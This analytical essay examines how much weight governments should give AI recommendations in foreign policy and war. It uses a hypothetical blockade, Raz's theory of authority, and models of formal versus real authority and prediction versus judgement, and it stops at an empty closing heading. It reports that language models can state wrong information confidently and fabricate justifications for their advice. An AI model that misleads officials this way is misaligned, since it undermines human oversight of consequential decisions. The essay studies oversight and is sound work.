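# How Much Authority AI Recommendations Should Have in Foreign Policy and Strategy

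## What a machine recommendation is and where it enters a decision

An algorithmic recommendation is the output of a statistical or artificial intelligence (AI) system that assesses a situation, forecasts an event, or proposes or ranks options for an official. It can be a flagged satellite image, a percentage, a ranked list of plans or a page of written advice. The official may follow, discount or reject it. Governments now have such systems for intelligence work, diplomacy and military planning, and researchers disagree about how much states should rely on them in decisions about threats, treaties or wars.

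The software that delivers the recommendation is a decision-support system, which informs or proposes a decision that a person formally takes. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), which the researcher Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the navigation app as an everyday example. The app proposes a route and warns of roadworks, but the driver still controls the car. The comparison makes military systems look slightly better than they are, because a driver learns within the hour whether the route was any good, whereas a government that stands firm in a crisis never sees what conciliation would have brought. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems back to the 1970s, when programmers built them from intricate decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from large quantities of data.

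### A blockade in five stages

In a hypothetical crisis, a coastal power announces that its navy will inspect all shipping bound for a neighbouring island, and on the first morning it turns back two gas tankers. The island has enough gas for eleven days. A third country, the island's ally, has a fleet within reach and a treaty that commits it to "assist". The ally's government has to work out what is happening and what to do. Its work falls into five stages: collection, assessment, forecast, options and decision. In a real crisis these stages overlap and repeat.

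Collection means gathering the facts. Satellites, radar, intercepted radio traffic and the transponders that broadcast merchant ships' positions produce far more data than analysts can read. Image-recognition software can count warships, and other programs can compare radar tracks with transponder signals to flag vessels that have stopped broadcasting. Wood and colleagues describe one such commercial product, MetaConstellation, made by the American firm Palantir. Palantir says it combines satellite, radar, acoustic and ship-transponder data and alerts users when conditions they have set are met. There is little independent evidence of how well it works, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the marketing.

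Assessment is the work of saying what the facts mean. Forty warships around an island could be an exercise, a bluff or the start of an invasion. A large language model, an AI system trained on text that writes answers to written prompts, can translate the intercepts, condense several hundred reports overnight and draft a paper setting out the rival readings. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, thought passing such material to ministers was delicate enough to commission a study of it. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, examined how to communicate AI-enriched intelligence to strategic decision-makers without losing rigour or transparency.

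The forecast comes next. Some of what the ally wants to know follows from physics and arithmetic: when the gas runs out, how far the blockading navy's missiles reach, and what the sea will be like on Thursday. Other things depend on people, such as whether the coastal power's leader will back down if a convoy sails. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes the same distinction and notes that we lack both accurate models of human interactions and directly observed data on them. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (2025), a joint report by the American Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and the British centre CETaS, found that the systems of the time still had difficulty predicting unforeseen flashpoints reliably. The obstacles it identifies include scarce and inconsistent data and the difficulty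 of modelling what individuals decide. The ally's problem is narrower because the blockade has already begun, but the ally still has to predict what one leader will decide.

At the options stage, the military term is "course of action", meaning one of several plans offered to a commander. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) describe the planning sequence they want to automate: analyse the mission, develop feasible courses of action, test them through wargames and simulation, and choose one. Software could give the ally a convoy along the northern route, a convoy along the southern route and an airlift, each with its timetable. A language model could add sanctions, a mediator or an appeal to the United Nations. Park and colleagues stress that courses of action depend heavily on a prior estimate of what the enemy will do,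 and that an error in the estimate carries into the plan. A convoy plan that reaches the cabinet may rest on a machine's ship count, a machine-drafted assessment and a machine forecast without showing any of them.

At the last stage the head of government decides. The closest thing to a trial of this stage is a workshop run for the Carnegie Endowment and described in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh 2024). Technology and regional experts considered a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan with an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military courses of action and explain the likely consequences. They immediately wanted to know why the assistant recommended what it did, and to weigh its output against the views of the human specialists in the room. The assistant became another source of advice that the group had to assess before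 trusting, which took time. A workshop with an imaginary machine can't establish how a real cabinet would behave on the tenth day of an eleven-day gas supply, but the experts' request for reasons was sensible, and whether it can be met depends on the kind of system.

### How the systems produce their output

A statistical model turns measured signs into a probability. Suppose the ally wants to know how likely the blockading navy is to use force against a merchant ship within two weeks. Researchers assemble a few hundred past naval stand-offs, record which signs observers could see beforehand and whether shots followed, and use a computer to give each sign a weight so that the model fits the record as closely as possible. For a new case, the model adds the weights of the signs that are present to a starting value and converts the total, s, into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).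 In an invented example, the model starts at −3.0 and adds 1.5 because the number of warships has doubled, 1.1 because the navy has cancelled leave, and 0.8 because state television now calls the inspections a matter of sovereignty. The total is 0.4, so p is about 60 per cent.

Anyone can see which sign moved that number, but the model can't show why cancelled leave tends to go with shooting, or whether this particular leader resembles the ones in the record. Larger machine-learning models spread the calculation across millions of weights or more, which makes even a single sign's contribution hard to identify. Holland Michel adds that these models include some randomness and may return different outputs for the same or similar inputs, so a user may not know why a given output appeared.

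Planning software works from a human-written description of the goal, the ships available, and the limits on fuel, speed, range and law. It generates combinations of moves, drops those that break a limit, scores the rest by a formula (days to deliver the gas, say, plus a penalty for expected losses) and returns the best it has found. The number of combinations grows very fast. If each of six escorts can take any of three routes at any of ten departure times, there are 30^6, or 729 million, possible assignments. Programs therefore often discard whole groups of plans early, so the plan they return may only be the best of those the search reached.

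A planner built on explicit rules is comparatively easy to audit because it can show which rule excluded a plan. Park and colleagues credit such systems with high interpretability, and report that planners that learn to go directly from raw data to output are criticized for lacking it. But transparency doesn't guarantee that the rules and scoring formula describe the right problem. If nobody encoded a telephone call to the blockading government as an option, the planner can't recommend one. Programmers can't solve this by adding rules until every possibility is covered. Holland Michel notes that rule-based systems of the 1980s became impossible to maintain when programmers tried to do so.

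A large language model writes its answer one fragment of text at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment based on the prompt and everything written so far, selects one, appends it and repeats. The probabilities come from training on an enormous body of text, and then further training that favours answers which people or automatic checks rate highly. Given the facts of the blockade, the model can write a fluent memorandum with options, risks and a preferred course, and it will give reasons if asked.

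A language model produces its reasons by the same process as its advice. They may reflect the computation that led to the recommendation, but the text alone doesn't show that they do. Likewise, if the model gives "a 70 per cent chance of escalation" (a step that raises the intensity or scope of a conflict), officials can't know how reliable that figure is until someone has compared the model's earlier percentages with events. CSET warns that language models can mislead users by presenting wrong information confidently and by fabricating justifications. Officials can see when a statistical model's number comes without an explanation, but they get no such warning from a language model because it always provides an explanation.

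One screen may show all of this together. Palantir describes MetaConstellation as containing image-recognition models, text analysis, alerts based on user-written rules and a box for questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another, so people should stop talking about "AI" in general. A minister can apply this by asking, when a briefing says "the AI assesses", which system produced the assessment and what information it used.

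### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion of control over military machines uses the image of a loop. A human is in the loop if a person must approve an action before it goes ahead. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop if the system acts and nobody can intervene. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses the American Patriot air-defence system to show how one machine can move between these categories. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected, so the human is in the loop. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself. An operator who watches and can halt it is on the loop, but if incoming missiles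 arrive too fast for the operator to intervene, the operator is in practice out of the loop.

In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense asks that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials often say that American policy requires a "human in the loop", but Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the phrase does not appear in it. He thinks a commander can meet the standard by authorising a missile that finds its own target and that nobody can recall after launch. Annett and Giordano, in *Losing the Loop* (2026), read the same directive as mandating human involvement in all operational engagements. The wording favours Horowitz, but it may change. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that President Trump has ordered an update of the policy.

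The image of a human in the loop has a different defect when applied to advice. A decision-support system by definition leaves the decision to a person, so every such system has a human in the loop, from a spreadsheet of fuel stocks to a program that writes the entire war plan. The label applies equally to a prime minister who has thought the matter through and one who has signed what came up on the screen. Annett and Giordano describe how, as systems rank and filter the options before anyone sees them, the human gradually shifts from decision-maker to supervisor while keeping formal authority. Holland Michel goes further, warning that once a single output merges several analyses that people used to do separately, the user may have nothing left to do except approve or reject it. Officials may also check machine output less than they should, a tendency known as automation bias. DiNapoli (2026)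 concludes in *The End of the Loop* that the Department of Defense should stop evaluating AI by the loop test and ask instead how, and to what extent, humans keep control of a process. The old terms are still somewhat useful for weapons, but DiNapoli seems right about advice, where what matters is how much effective control the person with the legal right to decide has over the decision.

### From the target to the war

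Armed forces sort decisions into three levels. A tactical decision concerns a single engagement, such as when the captain of an escort ship must judge whether a drone approaching a tanker is hostile and whether to shoot. An operational decision concerns a campaign, such as how an admiral should run convoys to an island over the next three weeks. A strategic decision concerns whether to fight, threaten or negotiate, and the government makes it.

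Machine output is easiest to test at the tactical level. A drone has a speed, a heading and a radar signature, so engineers can run recognition software against thousands of recorded tracks and count the errors. Operational plans are harder to test because they mix calculations about fuel and distance with guesses about an opponent. CSET finds commanders especially interested in AI at this level, where they must combine a great deal of information quickly. Strategic decisions offer very little to test against, because wars are few and data about them are limited. CSET also treats "What will the enemy do?" as a question with some uncertainty that no system can remove. A system's good record at a lower level is therefore no reason to trust it at a higher one. For example, identifying warships correctly 99 times in 100 doesn't show that software can judge whether a convoy should sail.

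Use has followed roughly the same gradient. In 2025 Blanchard and Bruun judged that AI support for setting the overall goals of a targeting effort was probably still more an aspiration than a reality, while systems that nominate targets were reportedly in service. They acknowledged that strategic uses such as wargaming might already influence those goals indirectly.

The international argument about military AI began at the bottom of this ladder, with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. States have debated them for years in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Blanchard and Bruun observe that these weapons were a clear and dramatic example of what military AI could mean. Their errors can also cause harm more directly. An autonomous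 weapon that mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat attacks it, whereas the same mistake in an advisory system harms nobody unless a person believes it and acts on it. Stewart and Hinds (2023), two advisers at the Red Cross, remarked in *Algorithms of war* that systems that support human decisions had received less attention. Diplomats continued to focus on autonomous weapons. Nadibaidze (2024) notes in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* that the United Nations' Pact for the Future, adopted that September, called for urgent progress in the talks on lethal autonomous weapons.

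Reports of decision-support systems in use in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine have since drawn attention away from the decision to fire. So has the arrival of language models, which can respond to questions on any subject. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that the debate over lethal autonomy risks overlooking that these models are entering strategic decision-making. It distinguishes three roles for them: a chatbot that advises, a system that proposes courses of action but cannot execute them, and an agent with authority to act.

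Some specialists still judge a system's danger by how directly it contributes to a strike. Wood and colleagues regard systems that nominate targets as much more fraught than those that only process intelligence, because a nomination bears directly on who lives or dies. That ranking is reasonable for a single strike but less convincing for the blockade, where an assessment that mistakes an exercise for an invasion could start a war and so lead to many strikes.

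The ICRC, in a submission to the United Nations, holds that these tools must support human decision-making and must not hinder or replace it. Few governments would object. The ally's prime minister has a 60 per cent forecast, a convoy plan with the top score and a well-written memorandum that recommends sailing at dawn, all of which count as support under this principle. But the principle leaves open how much weight such output should carry, in which decisions, and on what evidence.

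## Degrees of authority, from advice to delegation

The same forecast of a 60 per cent chance that a navy will fire on a merchant ship can go unread in an annex or prompt a fleet deployment, depending on what officials have agreed to do with it. A government can give a system's output roughly five degrees of authority.

| Degree | What the official does | Foreign-policy example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reads a finding that proposes nothing | Software counts the lorries crossing a border each night, and a desk officer reads the count |
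| Advice to be weighed | Considers the output alongside other reasons, then decides | An ambassador thinks a coup unlikely, a model puts it at 30 per cent, and the minister considers both before evacuating the embassy |
| Default | Follows the output unless there is a stated reason not to | A system rates applications to export machine tools, and a licensing officer who departs from the rating must write down why |
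| Replacement | Follows the output without weighing the case again | A government agrees in advance to accept a seismic network's verdict on whether a tremor was a nuclear test or an earthquake |
| Delegation | Makes no fresh decision in each case | Software freezes any bank transfer that matches a sanctions list |

Under a default, the official may still look for a reason to reject the AI's recommendation. Under replacement, the official is expected to stop looking, but someone still has to act on the recommendation and can refuse. Under delegation, it takes effect without anyone acting. Much therefore depends on what happens when the official does nothing. An officer who goes home early delays an export licence that needs a signature, but approves one that issues automatically at six o'clock unless someone objects. The automatic licence is a case of delegation with a veto, even if the ministry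 calls it a recommendation.

One system can also have different degrees of authority for different tasks. A cabinet might replace its own ship count with the software's but treat the software's forecast of a foreign leader's behaviour as one opinion among several.

### Raz on following instead of judging

The best-known account of replacement comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about governments and law. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's, and answers that an authority earns its position by serving the people under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) sets out the three claims behind this answer. An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. It normally has authority over them if they would comply better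 with those reasons by treating its directives as binding than by trying to follow the reasons directly. Once it issues a directive, the directive replaces those reasons in their deliberation. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* quotes Raz as saying that the decision "is not just another reason to be added to the others".

Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about water toys but wants the club to run well has reason to comply without working out whether the ban is wise, because the board is better placed to manage the marina. Raz compares the board's position to that of a court, where the parties don't reopen the case because the judge has heard both sides.

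Replacement guards against double counting, though it can sound servile. The invented blockade model in the previous section reached 60 per cent partly because the number of warships had doubled, which added 1.5 to its total. A minister who hears "60 per cent" and adds the warships' weight again will count them twice and arrive at 87 per cent. But the model's output can't replace information that never went into the model, such as a private telephone call from the blockading admiral.

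Raz also holds that an authority binds only people who would do better by following it, and only on matters where they would do better. His independence condition excludes from authority any matter that is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. In the encyclopedia's example, a man should pick his own friends even if a team of government psychologists could pick them better.

### Whether a machine can pass the test

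A machine can fairly easily qualify as an authority on narrow questions. If software identifies warships more accurately than analysts do, the analysts will be right more often if they accept its identifications. Some philosophers would still deny that the software is an authority. Himma, in *The Nature of Authority* (2024), argues that authoritative directives must come from personal, rational beings with the power to impose their will, and software doesn't obviously meet any of these conditions. The objection changes little in a ministry, though, because the minister can order staff to follow the software's output, and the minister's order then binds them.

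Knowing whether the machine qualifies is a harder problem. Raz requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and Placani doubts that they often can. Her examples are domestic, but there is more reason for doubt when the decisions are larger, because strategic advice leaves far less of a record to check than ship recognition does. Placani also points out that people sometimes cannot determine whether following the authority improved matters. If a government accepts a humiliating compromise and avoids a small war, its ministers may disagree for decades about whether it did well. So a machine could be the better strategist without a government having good grounds to treat it as one.

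Even if the record existed, the independence condition might still keep the decision for war in human hands. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the soundness of outcomes cannot fully explain democratic authority. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) holds that the people who exercise power in an institution should be those with the authority to do so within it, and that the more an institution matters in people's lives, the more important it is that this authority come from them. Raz replies to those who insist on personal judgement whatever the consequences that it can be immoral to act on one's own view when one will act worse by doing so. This reply is strong against a head of government, because other people die in the wars that leaders choose. But the stake here is the public's claim to be governed by those it chose, and a leader can honour that claim while giving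 a machine's advice a great deal of weight, provided the leader remains free to refuse it. The independence condition is therefore a good argument against replacement and delegation in decisions for war, but a weak argument against giving weight to AI advice.

The encyclopedia separates theoretical authority, which gives a reason to believe something (a doctor's diagnosis), from practical authority, which gives a reason to act. The philosopher Stephen Darwall tests Raz's account with a financial adviser whose client would do better by following every instruction. A client who ignores the adviser may be foolish but isn't answerable to the adviser, who has no standing to demand compliance. Raz could respond that the adviser only makes conditional recommendations, such as "if you want the money, buy these shares". A convoy plan is also conditional, amounting to "if the aim is to deliver gas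 within eleven days at the lowest expected loss, take the northern route". The software may be the best available authority on that whole conditional but have no authority over whether the government should adopt the aim.

Deference to AI can also concern belief alone. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers whether the output of a demonstrably superior system should replace a user's own reasons for believing something. The argument for replacement is that if the system is right more often than the user, mixing in the user's own view can only make the result less accurate. Lange rejects this, partly because users tend to assume that such a system has already considered whatever they know, and partly because its errors are hard to spot. A human expert who is out of his depth may hesitate or contradict himself, but Lange notes that AI systems lack such markers of failure. Replacement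 can also leave a user with no reasons for a belief, as when a doctor gives up her own reasons to adopt an unexplained diagnosis.

Lange proposes instead that the output should count as one contributing reason. The user defers to the system unless one of four exceptions applies: the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system; there is evidence of bias or recurring error; a comparably reliable human or machine disagrees; or the user has relevant evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. This procedure is closer to following a default than to weighing reasons, but it gives sensible results for the blockade. The user accepts the ship count unless another sensor contradicts it, but does not defer to a forecast of one leader's nerve, because no one has validated the system on that leader.

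### When overriding pays

The track-record argument depends on the assumption that an official can't tell good overrides from bad ones. Suppose an official and a system each judge whether shipments break sanctions, and they disagree in 100 cases. Because the answer is yes or no, one of them must be right each time. If the system is right in 60 cases and the official in 40, an official who always overrides the system makes 20 fewer correct decisions than one who always defers.

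Suppose he overrides in only 20 of the cases and is right in 14 of them. He gains those 14 and loses the 6 in which the system was right, which raises the total from 60 to 68. If he is right in only 8 of the 20, the total falls to 56, below what he would get by always deferring. In general, overriding in k cases and being right in a share q of them changes the total by k(2q − 1), which is positive only when q is above one half. An official who is the worse judge overall can therefore still improve the results, but only if he can pick out cases in which he is right more than half the time.

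The official may not notice that the system's judgment is better than his. Suppose both have assessed 1,000 shipments, agreed on 900 and been right about 855 of those. If the system was right in 60 of the 100 disagreements and the official in the other 40, their overall scores are 91.5 and 89.5 per cent. The official will feel little pressure to defer over a gap of two points, even though he is wrong in most of their disagreements.

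An official may also overrate his ability to spot exceptions. Someone whose overrides are right only half the time in the long run would still get at least fourteen out of twenty right about 6 per cent of the time. A busy licensing officer can gather enough cases to tell skill from luck, but a prime minister cannot, because he will not face even twenty blockades. Experiments are needed to measure whether officials override in the right places in practice.

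Critics have raised a version of this difficulty against Raz. They argue that to know when to set a rule aside, a person must redo the deliberation the rule was supposed to spare them. Raz answers that people should depart from a rule only in clear cases. That seems right, provided that officials judge a case clear by whether past departures in similar cases turned out well, not by how sure they feel.

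The threshold of one half applies only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a wrongful delay, an official is justified in refusing a machine's recommendation to strike if the official has more than a 10 per cent chance of being right. Overriding a recommendation to wait would require more than a 90 per cent chance.

### Who decides when the adviser knows more

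So far the official has been choosing how much to defer. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why the choice may be largely out of the official's hands. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Their model has a principal, who holds the formal right, and a subordinate, who proposes projects. All the projects look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one would be very damaging. With probability E the principal learns what each project is worth and picks her favourite, which brings her a benefit B. With probability e the subordinate learns the same and proposes *his* favourite, which brings her αB on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, she can expect

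EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The second term covers the cases in which she knows nothing and he knows everything. She could overrule him, but she might then pick the damaging project, so she approves his choice.

In a hypothetical example, a minister has time to master 20 of 100 decisions, and her planning software has a proposal ready in 90% of cases. She decides the 20 herself. The software has proposals for 72 of the other 80, and she signs them all. Nothing happens on the remaining 8. She has formal authority over all 100 decisions but real authority over only 20.

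If the principal's favourite option is worth 100 to her and the software's is worth 70 on average, signing the software's proposal is her best move whenever she is uninformed. This differs from automation bias because she isn't being lazy or gullible. Better software also gives her less reason to inform herself. In the model, her gain from investigating is proportional to (1 − αe)B, where B is the value of her favourite option (100), α is the fraction of that value the software's option gives her on average (0.7), and e is the probability that the software has a proposal. The expression equals 65 if the software has a proposal half the time and 30 if it always has one. Aghion and Tirole find that an overloaded or rushed principal also checks less carefully, and may not check at all if she trusts the subordinate enough.

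In the model, a main benefit of handing over the formal right to decide is that the subordinate works harder to gather information once nobody can overrule him. This argument for delegation has little force for software, because a planning program searches just as thoroughly whether or not a minister may reject the result. The program also has no career to advance, although α can still be low if its scoring formula omits something the minister cares about. The rest of the theory supports delegating decisions that matter little to the principal, or on which she can trust the subordinate's aims, so sending a convoy through a blockade is a poor candidate.

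In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an analyst who receives a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. The analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the system produces a new plan using what is already in the area, which means a munition with a larger blast radius, and updates the harm estimate. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh the target's possible escape against the extra harm. People choose at every step, but the ranking, the options and the harm estimate they use to judge the options all come from the same system. Unless they have a separate source for at least one of these, they have little real authority.

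Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, with a correction for proposals that subordinates hold back because they expect a refusal. A ministry could likewise count how often officials overrule its software. A count of zero could mean that the software's recommendations are excellent or that officials approve them without reading them.

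### An alarm, a strike list and a missing option

The same report from monitoring software can serve as information, a default or a delegated decision, depending on what the government has committed to do in response. Suppose two states have agreed to keep missile launchers a hundred kilometres from their border, and the software reports a violation with 92 per cent probability. If the government has made no commitment, the report is information, since it doesn't propose any action. If the government has publicly promised to suspend the treaty after any violation, suspension becomes the default, and a minister who wants to wait must explain why. If a statute suspends the treaty automatically after such a report, the decision has been delegated to the software.

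The word "violation" also combines a factual claim with a legal interpretation. The government might reasonably rely on the software instead of an analyst to identify launchers in a picture of the site. But a good record with photographs is no evidence that the software can judge whether the treaty covers training launchers. If wrongly suspending the treaty would be nine times as bad as wrongly waiting, even a reliable figure of 92 per cent would only just justify suspension.

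A default strike list can leave an officer too little time to review it. Suppose a system nominates 80 targets, and each goes forward unless an officer removes it within two hours. The officer may reject any target for a good reason but has only 90 seconds for each, which is rarely long enough to find one, so for most of the list the default is delegation in practice. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement they call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the principal steps in afterwards only if the loss is large enough to justify reversing course. That suits a frozen bank transfer, which an official can release the next morning, but not a strike, which nobody can reverse.

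The scale measures how much weight an output carries, so it doesn't cover options the system never displayed. In the example of the island's ally, the planner offers two convoys and an airlift, and the prime minister chooses the airlift because she distrusts the top-ranked convoy. A log would record an override, and a newspaper might praise her independence. But the list had already settled the policy and left her to choose only the means, since all three plans break the blockade and nobody had encoded the option of telephoning the government that imposed it.

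In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate chooses how much of what he has learned to pass on. *Lecture I* (2024), on governing the "Algorithmic City", argues that political philosophers have mostly understood authority as the right to coerce and have largely overlooked the power to shape behaviour in advance. Leaving an option off a list is a clear case of that power, and it may happen unintentionally. The effect on the cabinet is the same whether a programmer never thought of diplomacy or deliberately left it out.

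The prime minister still has some leverage. Aghion and Tirole note that when a subordinate's information can be verified, even an uninformed principal can withhold approval until the subordinate discloses enough to rule out the harmful project. The prime minister could likewise demand a rule-based planner's record of the plans it discarded. That record won't include the telephone call, so she also needs people who have thought about the problem without the software. If she asks two diplomats to write down their own options before anyone opens the program, she will at least find out that the telephone call is missing from the program's options.

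## Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that as machine prediction gets cheaper, the human part of a decision becomes more valuable. By their reasoning, a better planning program would increase the prime minister's need for her two diplomats. The US Air Force Academy already teaches future officers the division of labour behind this argument. Its course unit *Prediction Machines* teaches that AI "is fundamentally prediction" and that a decision also needs human judgement.

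### Why cheap forecasts might raise the value of judgement

An earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2020), divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction is meant in the broad statistical sense of using available information to fill in what is missing, so a program that recognises a tank in a photograph is predicting, as is one that forecasts a coup. Judgement means deciding what each possible outcome is worth. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, explains the difference with a weather forecast. The forecast gives a chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet or carrying one.

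Machine learning has made prediction cheaper. When a good gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheap bread raises the demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that cheaper prediction raises the demand for judgement in the same way, because somebody has to decide what the outcomes in each new forecast are worth. In their view, machines can't do this because they don't understand why a prediction matters.

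The last step concerns war. AI does best with plentiful data and a settled aim, which Goldfarb and Lindsay think logistics and administration often have. Intelligence work tends to have plenty of data but difficult judgements, so they would have people and machines share it. Where the aim is clear but the data are poor, automation is risky, because a weapon following its instructions may attack the wrong people. Strategy and command usually have poor data and difficult judgements, so people have the advantage. The essay allows for full automation where officials can specify in advance what to do in every situation. One judgement can then cover thousands of cases, as when a bank's software applies a sanctions list.

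The economic model behind the argument comes from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. An official must choose an action x without knowing the state of the world, θ. A prediction s changes the probabilities of the possible states, and the official picks the action with the highest expected payoff:

max over x of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ|s).

Here u(x, θ) is what action x is worth if θ turns out to be true, and F(θ|s) gives the probabilities after the prediction. Standard theory takes u as known. Agrawal and colleagues assume instead that somebody has to work out u, which takes time and effort, and they call this work judgement.

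Suppose a government can stay neutral in a civil war or recognise the rebels, who will capture the capital with probability μ. Recognition will turn out either well for the government, with a payoff of R, or badly, with a payoff of r. Ministers haven't thought about what recognition would be worth in either case, so they put the chance of R at v whether the rebels win or lose. The expected payoff is

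μ[vR + (1 − v)r] + (1 − μ)[vR + (1 − v)r] = vR + (1 − v)r.

The forecast, μ, no longer appears in the expression, so ministers who don't know whether they want the rebels as allies gain nothing from learning that the rebels have a 90 per cent chance of winning.

This supports Goldfarb and Lindsay, but Agrawal and colleagues also find that prediction and judgement are complements only "as long as judgment isn't too difficult". If officials can't work out the payoffs, more forecasts won't help them. Goldfarb and Lindsay insist that judgement in war is especially hard, so their claim that judgement becomes more valuable as predictions become easier to obtain is least secure for the decisions that concern them most.

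### A decision to mobilise

An invented example shows how much the decision depends on judgement. A rival will attack with probability 0.2. An attack causes a loss of 100 units if the state is unready and 40 if it is ready, and mobilising adds a loss of 10 whether or not the attack comes. The units can stand for anything the government cares about, including lives, money and territory.

| Case | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from mobilising | Better choice |
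|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 18 | Mobilise |
| Leaders value the cost of mobilising at 15 | 20 | 15 + 0.2 × 40 = 23 | Wait |
| Mobilising alarms the rival and raises the chance of attack to 0.3 | 20 | 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 22 | Wait |

In the second case, the forecast stays the same but the decision changes. Leaders might rate the downside of calling up reservists at 15 because it would leave hospitals without staff, or because they promised voters they wouldn't do it. Even a perfectly accurate forecast couldn't show whether that rating was right.

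Different values don't always lead to different decisions, though. Being ready saves 60 if the attack comes, so if the probability of attack is p, mobilising is worthwhile when its burden is less than 60p. At p = 0.2 the limit is 12, so leaders who put the burden at 10 would mobilise and those who put it at 15 would wait. At p = 0.4 the limit is 24 and both groups would mobilise. At p = 0.1 it is 6 and both would wait. They disagree only when the forecast is between about 17 and 25 per cent, so a better forecast that falls outside that range could settle the argument without anyone changing their values.

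In the third case, the government needs to know how likely an attack is if it waits and how likely one is if it mobilises, and a single figure of 20 per cent doesn't give both. With the original costs, mobilising stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance of attack above 25 per cent, so an increase of five percentage points is enough to cancel the benefit. A model fitted to past crises may badly misestimate the effect of mobilising, because governments tend to mobilise when they already fear an attack. Mobilisation would therefore often precede attacks in the record even if it had never caused one.

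Comparing average losses is also a choice. If the attack comes, the state loses 100 by waiting and at most 55 by mobilising, so a leader who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome might mobilise in all three cases.

### How values get into a forecast

Unlike the forecast discussed so far, real forecasts already contain value judgements before leaders add their own. Before a model can learn from past crises, somebody has to label each one "attack" or "no attack". If the labellers counted border skirmishes as attacks, the 20 per cent might consist of a 15 per cent chance of a skirmish with a loss of 10 and a 5 per cent chance of an invasion with a loss of 100. Waiting would then lose only 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.5 on average, which is less than mobilising would lose. A minister who took "attack" to mean "invasion" would mobilise unnecessarily.

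Developers make another value judgement when they set the penalty for each kind of error. Suppose they penalise errors on crises that ended in attack five times as heavily as errors on the others. A model that fits these penalties perfectly turns a true probability p into 5p / (5p + 1 − p), so 20 per cent becomes about 56 per cent. That may be sensible for an alarm, but a cabinet that multiplies 56 per cent by a loss of 100 counts the badness of a missed attack twice. It will mobilise even if it values the loss from mobilising itself at 15, because the expected losses now appear to be 37 for mobilising and 56 for waiting.

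Kasy (2026) argues in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* that AI applications typically cause controversy because people disagree about the objective, and much less because the system failed to achieve it. For example, the alarm did what its developers asked, but a cabinet might still object to the objective they gave it.

Value weights are hardest to see in a ranked list. Suppose a program scores sanctions packages by the loss to the target minus w times the loss at home. Package A costs the target 12 billion dollars and the home economy 5 billion. Package B costs the target 8 billion and the home economy 2 billion. If w is 1, A scores 7 and B scores 6. If w is 2, A scores 2 and B scores 4. The order changes when w is 4/3, but the minister sees only which package came first. Anything the formula omits, such as a shortage of medicine in the target country, has a weight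 of zero.

Checking the program's accuracy wouldn't expose this, since all four cost estimates may be correct, and no record of past accuracy could show whether w should have been 1 or 2. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, observes that the usual reasons for trusting a system, such as validation and the quality of its data, help least when the system generates plans and predictions.

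Wording can also influence a choice between plans. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* cites psychological studies in which people's decisions depended on whether the same information emphasised gains or losses. An evacuation plan may win more support in cabinet if it is described as saving 800 of 1,000 citizens than if it is described as losing 200, and a program that writes the summaries has to use one description or the other.

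### When the machine advises on ends

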